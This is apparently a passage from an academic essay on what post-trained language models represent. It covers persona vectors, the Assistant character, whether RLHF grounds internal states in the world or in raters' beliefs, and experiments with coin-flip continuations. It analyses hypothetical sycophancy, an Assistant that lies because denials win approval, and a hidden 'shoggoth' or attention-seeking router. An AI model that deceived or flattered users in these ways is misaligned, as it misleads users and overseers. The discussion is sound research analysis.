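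Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar patterns of activity that control character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training could strengthen these patterns. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It was already present in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers pushed a chatbot's activity away from this pattern, the chatbot appeared to stop identifying as an AI.

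These interventions are good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but they don't show that it adds nothing. Minder and colleagues (2025) found some features that existed only after post-training, though these made up less than one per cent of the total. They often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or responses to false information. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case post-training reuses less than the evidence suggests.

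One objection is that the view is hard to refute. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that the sum was right, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, much as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if every unhuman mistake can count as bad acting, mistakes can hardly count against the view. Stronger evidence against it would be that the Assistant's words served some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist uses the numbers in a character's dialogue to send coded messages.

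It is also unclear what it means for a network to be a model of the Assistant. If a network imitates Barack Obama badly, recordings of his speeches can show the error. The Assistant, however, does not exist outside the texts and training that create it. A chatbot can be compared with the documents developers write to describe the character, but Marks and colleagues think that Anthropic's constitution partly constitutes Claude. If so, the constitution is more like a specification for Claude than a record of it.

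Marks and colleagues discuss a hypothetical network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying.

A chatbot may give answer C while its internal states favour A, a myth, for either of two reasons. The Assistant may believe the myth but deny it because denials win approval. In that case, features that are active when fictional characters lie should also be active as the chatbot writes C, and training may have made it more inclined to lie about other things. Alternatively, the Assistant may believe C, and the state that favours A may belong to the network's representation of people who post on forums. Researchers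 should then find no sign of deceit, and the A state should become more influential when the network writes as one of those people.

### States with new functions

A network might also keep much the same internal states through post-training while the states come to serve a new purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the numbers inside a language model could be about joints or arthritis, when the model has received only text. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that internal states can represent things and ask whether any of them are beliefs. Both give RLHF an important part in the answer, and their arguments have a common core:

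1. An internal state can carry information about the world even if the network learns only from text, because the people who wrote the text live in the world.
2. What a state is supposed to do depends on why evolution, learning or training kept it.
3. Pretraining generally keeps a state if it helps to predict text, whether or not the text is true.
4. Preference training can also reward true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
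5. Preference training can therefore keep a state because it carries information about the world, which gives the state the function of tracking the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states refer to things outside language, and add that this doesn't require a mind or any understanding. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that some of these states can be beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false. Imagination has no such standard, so someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one.

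The third premise may be too strong. In their later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as in networks like the one trained on Othello moves. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that an accurate internal picture of the world is still only a means to good prediction. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, it would not be a mistake by the standard of pretraining. They allow exceptions when developers choose text because it is true, or when a system has a properly connected camera.

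**What seems true to raters.** The fourth premise is the weakest, because raters reward answers that seem true to them, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and leave it open. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) develops it by comparing a language model with a frog. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but an internal state that supports a popular myth keeps earning rewards as long as raters believe the myth. Cojocariu concludes that the network's connection to the world is only borrowed from its raters.

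One reply is that people also depend on intermediaries. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and instruments, though they accept that language models differ substantially from living things in depending entirely on such sources. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a similar doubt arises about perception, which may connect us only to how things look. These replies show that a connection can be indirect, but they don't explain why training would favour the truth when raters are wrong.

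Whether training selects a state that tracks the facts or one that tracks raters' beliefs depends largely on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose they judge answers to 100 health questions and misjudge 10. If the mistakes are random, a state that tracks the facts is rewarded 90 times, and no other state can be expected to do better, because nothing predicts the mistakes. Training would then keep the state because it tracks the facts. But if all the raters share the same 10 misconceptions, a state that tracks their beliefs is rewarded 100 times, and training will select that state instead.

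Suppose knuckle cracking did cause arthritis. Raters who had read the research would have known this and rewarded A, so their rewards depend indirectly on the facts about joints. Raters who had only heard the myth would have rewarded A either way. The objection therefore succeeds for some questions and fails for others, and one network could have states that track the world on some subjects and popular opinion on others. The objection is most serious for widely shared myths and for answers that raters have no time to check, because raters then approve of wrong answers for predictable reasons.

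Cojocariu also makes a much broader claim, that living things achieve a connection to the world before they have language. A child, for example, has a connection to cats before learning the word "cat". On this account, no test of a system's use of language could distinguish a real connection from great fluency. That conclusion follows only if we accept the theory of meaning behind it, which Coelho Mollo and Millière do not. The point about raters is worth taking seriously even without that theory.

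**Measuring belief.** Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement p. Ask whether p is the case, and add up the probabilities of every way of saying yes and every way of saying no. Then

credence in p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose the chatbot is asked "Is it the case that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" If it says yes with probability 3 per cent, no with 57 per cent and something noncommittal otherwise, its credence is 0.03/0.60, or 0.05, so by this measure it hardly believes the myth. But Hofweber and colleagues warn that the measure fails for models that have learned to lie, so it can't settle a case in which the internal states and the answer disagree.

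What the A state represents depends on why training kept it. If training kept it for tracking facts about joints, the state is an error, and the chatbot may hold contradictory beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would call that irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it. If training kept the A state only because it predicts forum posts, the state is working correctly and doesn't contradict C.

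Researchers could look for the difference by giving the chatbot tasks where the facts matter but nobody mentions the myth, such as planning hand care for a pianist. If the A state affects the plan, the network is using it as information about joints. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the network, one with raters who know the research and one with raters who believe common myths. If the two copies then used different internal states to answer health questions, the raters' beliefs would have helped determine what those states track.

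Coelho Mollo and Millière have since suggested that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. A state might track something like whether an answer would satisfy an informed person in a hurry, rather than whether it is true or widely believed. People have no everyday word for that property, but it could predict rewards very well.

### An agent or tool shaped to please

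If the score is what training raises, perhaps a chatbot is no longer a model of anything. The earlier comparison with a shopping list suggests an argument for this:

1. A model of something is at fault when it fails to match its target.
2. In reinforcement learning, an answer is at fault when it scores badly, and it doesn't have to match any existing text.
3. Reinforcement learning can produce systems that pursue goals without imitating anyone.
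4. A chatbot that has gone through enough of it is therefore an agent or tool for winning approval, and not a model.

On this view, a chatbot as a whole isn't a model of human preferences, but it may contain one and use it, much as a shopper isn't a model of the supermarket but may carry a map of it. A network that is very good at pleasing raters probably needs internal states that track what raters like, which gives us a reason to expect such a model inside the chatbot.

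Games provide good evidence for the third premise. Marks and colleagues cite Silver and colleagues (2017), whose networks started from random parameters and reached superhuman play in chess and Go without studying any human games. But a chatbot starts from a network that can already write as people with goals, so training may have little need to create other goals. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

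Experiments have given conflicting results on how much post-training can add. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, whereas Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make a model more likely to have goals that don't belong to any character it plays. They have not noticed their own view becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression.

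Views also differ on where the goals would be. In one view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In another, it is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility they call a router. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users talking might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue attention even if none of the characters cared about it.

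A router of this kind could explain the knuckle case. Most users would get answer C from a well-informed character, while someone who plainly believed the myth might get A from a folksier one. The state that favours A would then be a second answer for people who would like it. A sycophantic Assistant would behave the same way, so we can't tell from conversations which explanation is right. To find out, researchers could weaken the pattern that Chen and colleagues found for sycophancy. If the chatbot stopped giving A to believers, that would suggest the switching was a trait of the Assistant. Something outside the Assistant would be a better explanation if the switching continued.

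### Evidence from outside the conversation

Almost all post-training concerns the Assistant's answers, so what a network writes outside that role is also informative. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format. The network continued the sentence as if it were a line in the data file of a programming notebook, much as a base model might, rather than writing a poem. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth picture, because the network shows no consistent goals when it isn't writing as the Assistant.

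In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues found behaviour that a pure predictor should not show. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and set one of two tasks, depending on the result. One was a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, such as working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and the other was a task it tends to avoid, such as writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the network had to continue the user's words.

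In this example, the post-trained network continued with "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time, and with "tails" only 1 per cent of the time. The message had 50 versions, which paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five avoided tasks and assigned each pair to heads and tails both ways. Across these versions, the post-trained network gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

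This is strong evidence against the strict conditioning hypothesis, at least for this model. In ordinary text, how a coin lands doesn't depend on what an AI would like to do next, and the words were the user's, not the Assistant's. The result is also evidence against the mildest reading of "slightly skewed", in which approval changes only the kinds of answers that raters scored. But the experiment doesn't show that the network has goals of its own. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to the other voices the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Marks and colleagues consider all of these explanations possible.

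Researchers could run a simpler version with the knuckle example by giving a post-trained network and its base model the opening of a 1990s forum thread and comparing how often each continues with the myth. If both did so about 60 per cent of the time, post-training would have left the network's ability to predict other writers intact. If the post-trained network wrote the myth much less often, it would have become worse at predicting forum posts, just as post-trained models became worse at predicting players in repeated games.

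### Which views can be true together

The text view and the function view mostly answer different questions. A fine-tuned network can be a model of a skewed distribution of text in the statistical sense, and some of its states can also represent joints in the functional sense. Similarly, the thermometer perfectly matched its reference instrument while the height of its liquid represented the temperature of a room. The two views would conflict if the text view included the claim that the network represents only text.

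Shanahan denies that a language model's internal workings can be sensitive to truth, which contradicts Hofweber and colleagues, but they disagree less than it seems. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan imagines a system that makes claims about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then fine-tunes its language model against the false ones. Shanahan writes that talk of beliefs would "perhaps be less problematic" for such a system. Preference training with careful raters is much like this procedure, so part of the disagreement is about how good the checking has to be.

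The character view fits with the text view, because working out who is speaking is one way to predict text. The character can also be a "model of" something in the scientific sense, but with the roles reversed. When Marks and colleagues use the Assistant's traits to predict what a chatbot will do, the character is the model and the chatbot is the target. If the fidelity criteria are modest, the character only has to yield successful predictions, which it could do even if a router were choosing between characters. The stronger claim, that the network contains states for the Assistant's traits and uses them to write its answers, needs evidence like the feature experiments.

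The agent view is compatible with the function view, since something that pursues a goal usually has to track the world. It conflicts with the character view only where it places goals outside every character. In the knuckle case, researchers could test whether anything other than the Assistant's own traits decides which answer the chatbot gives a user who believes the myth.
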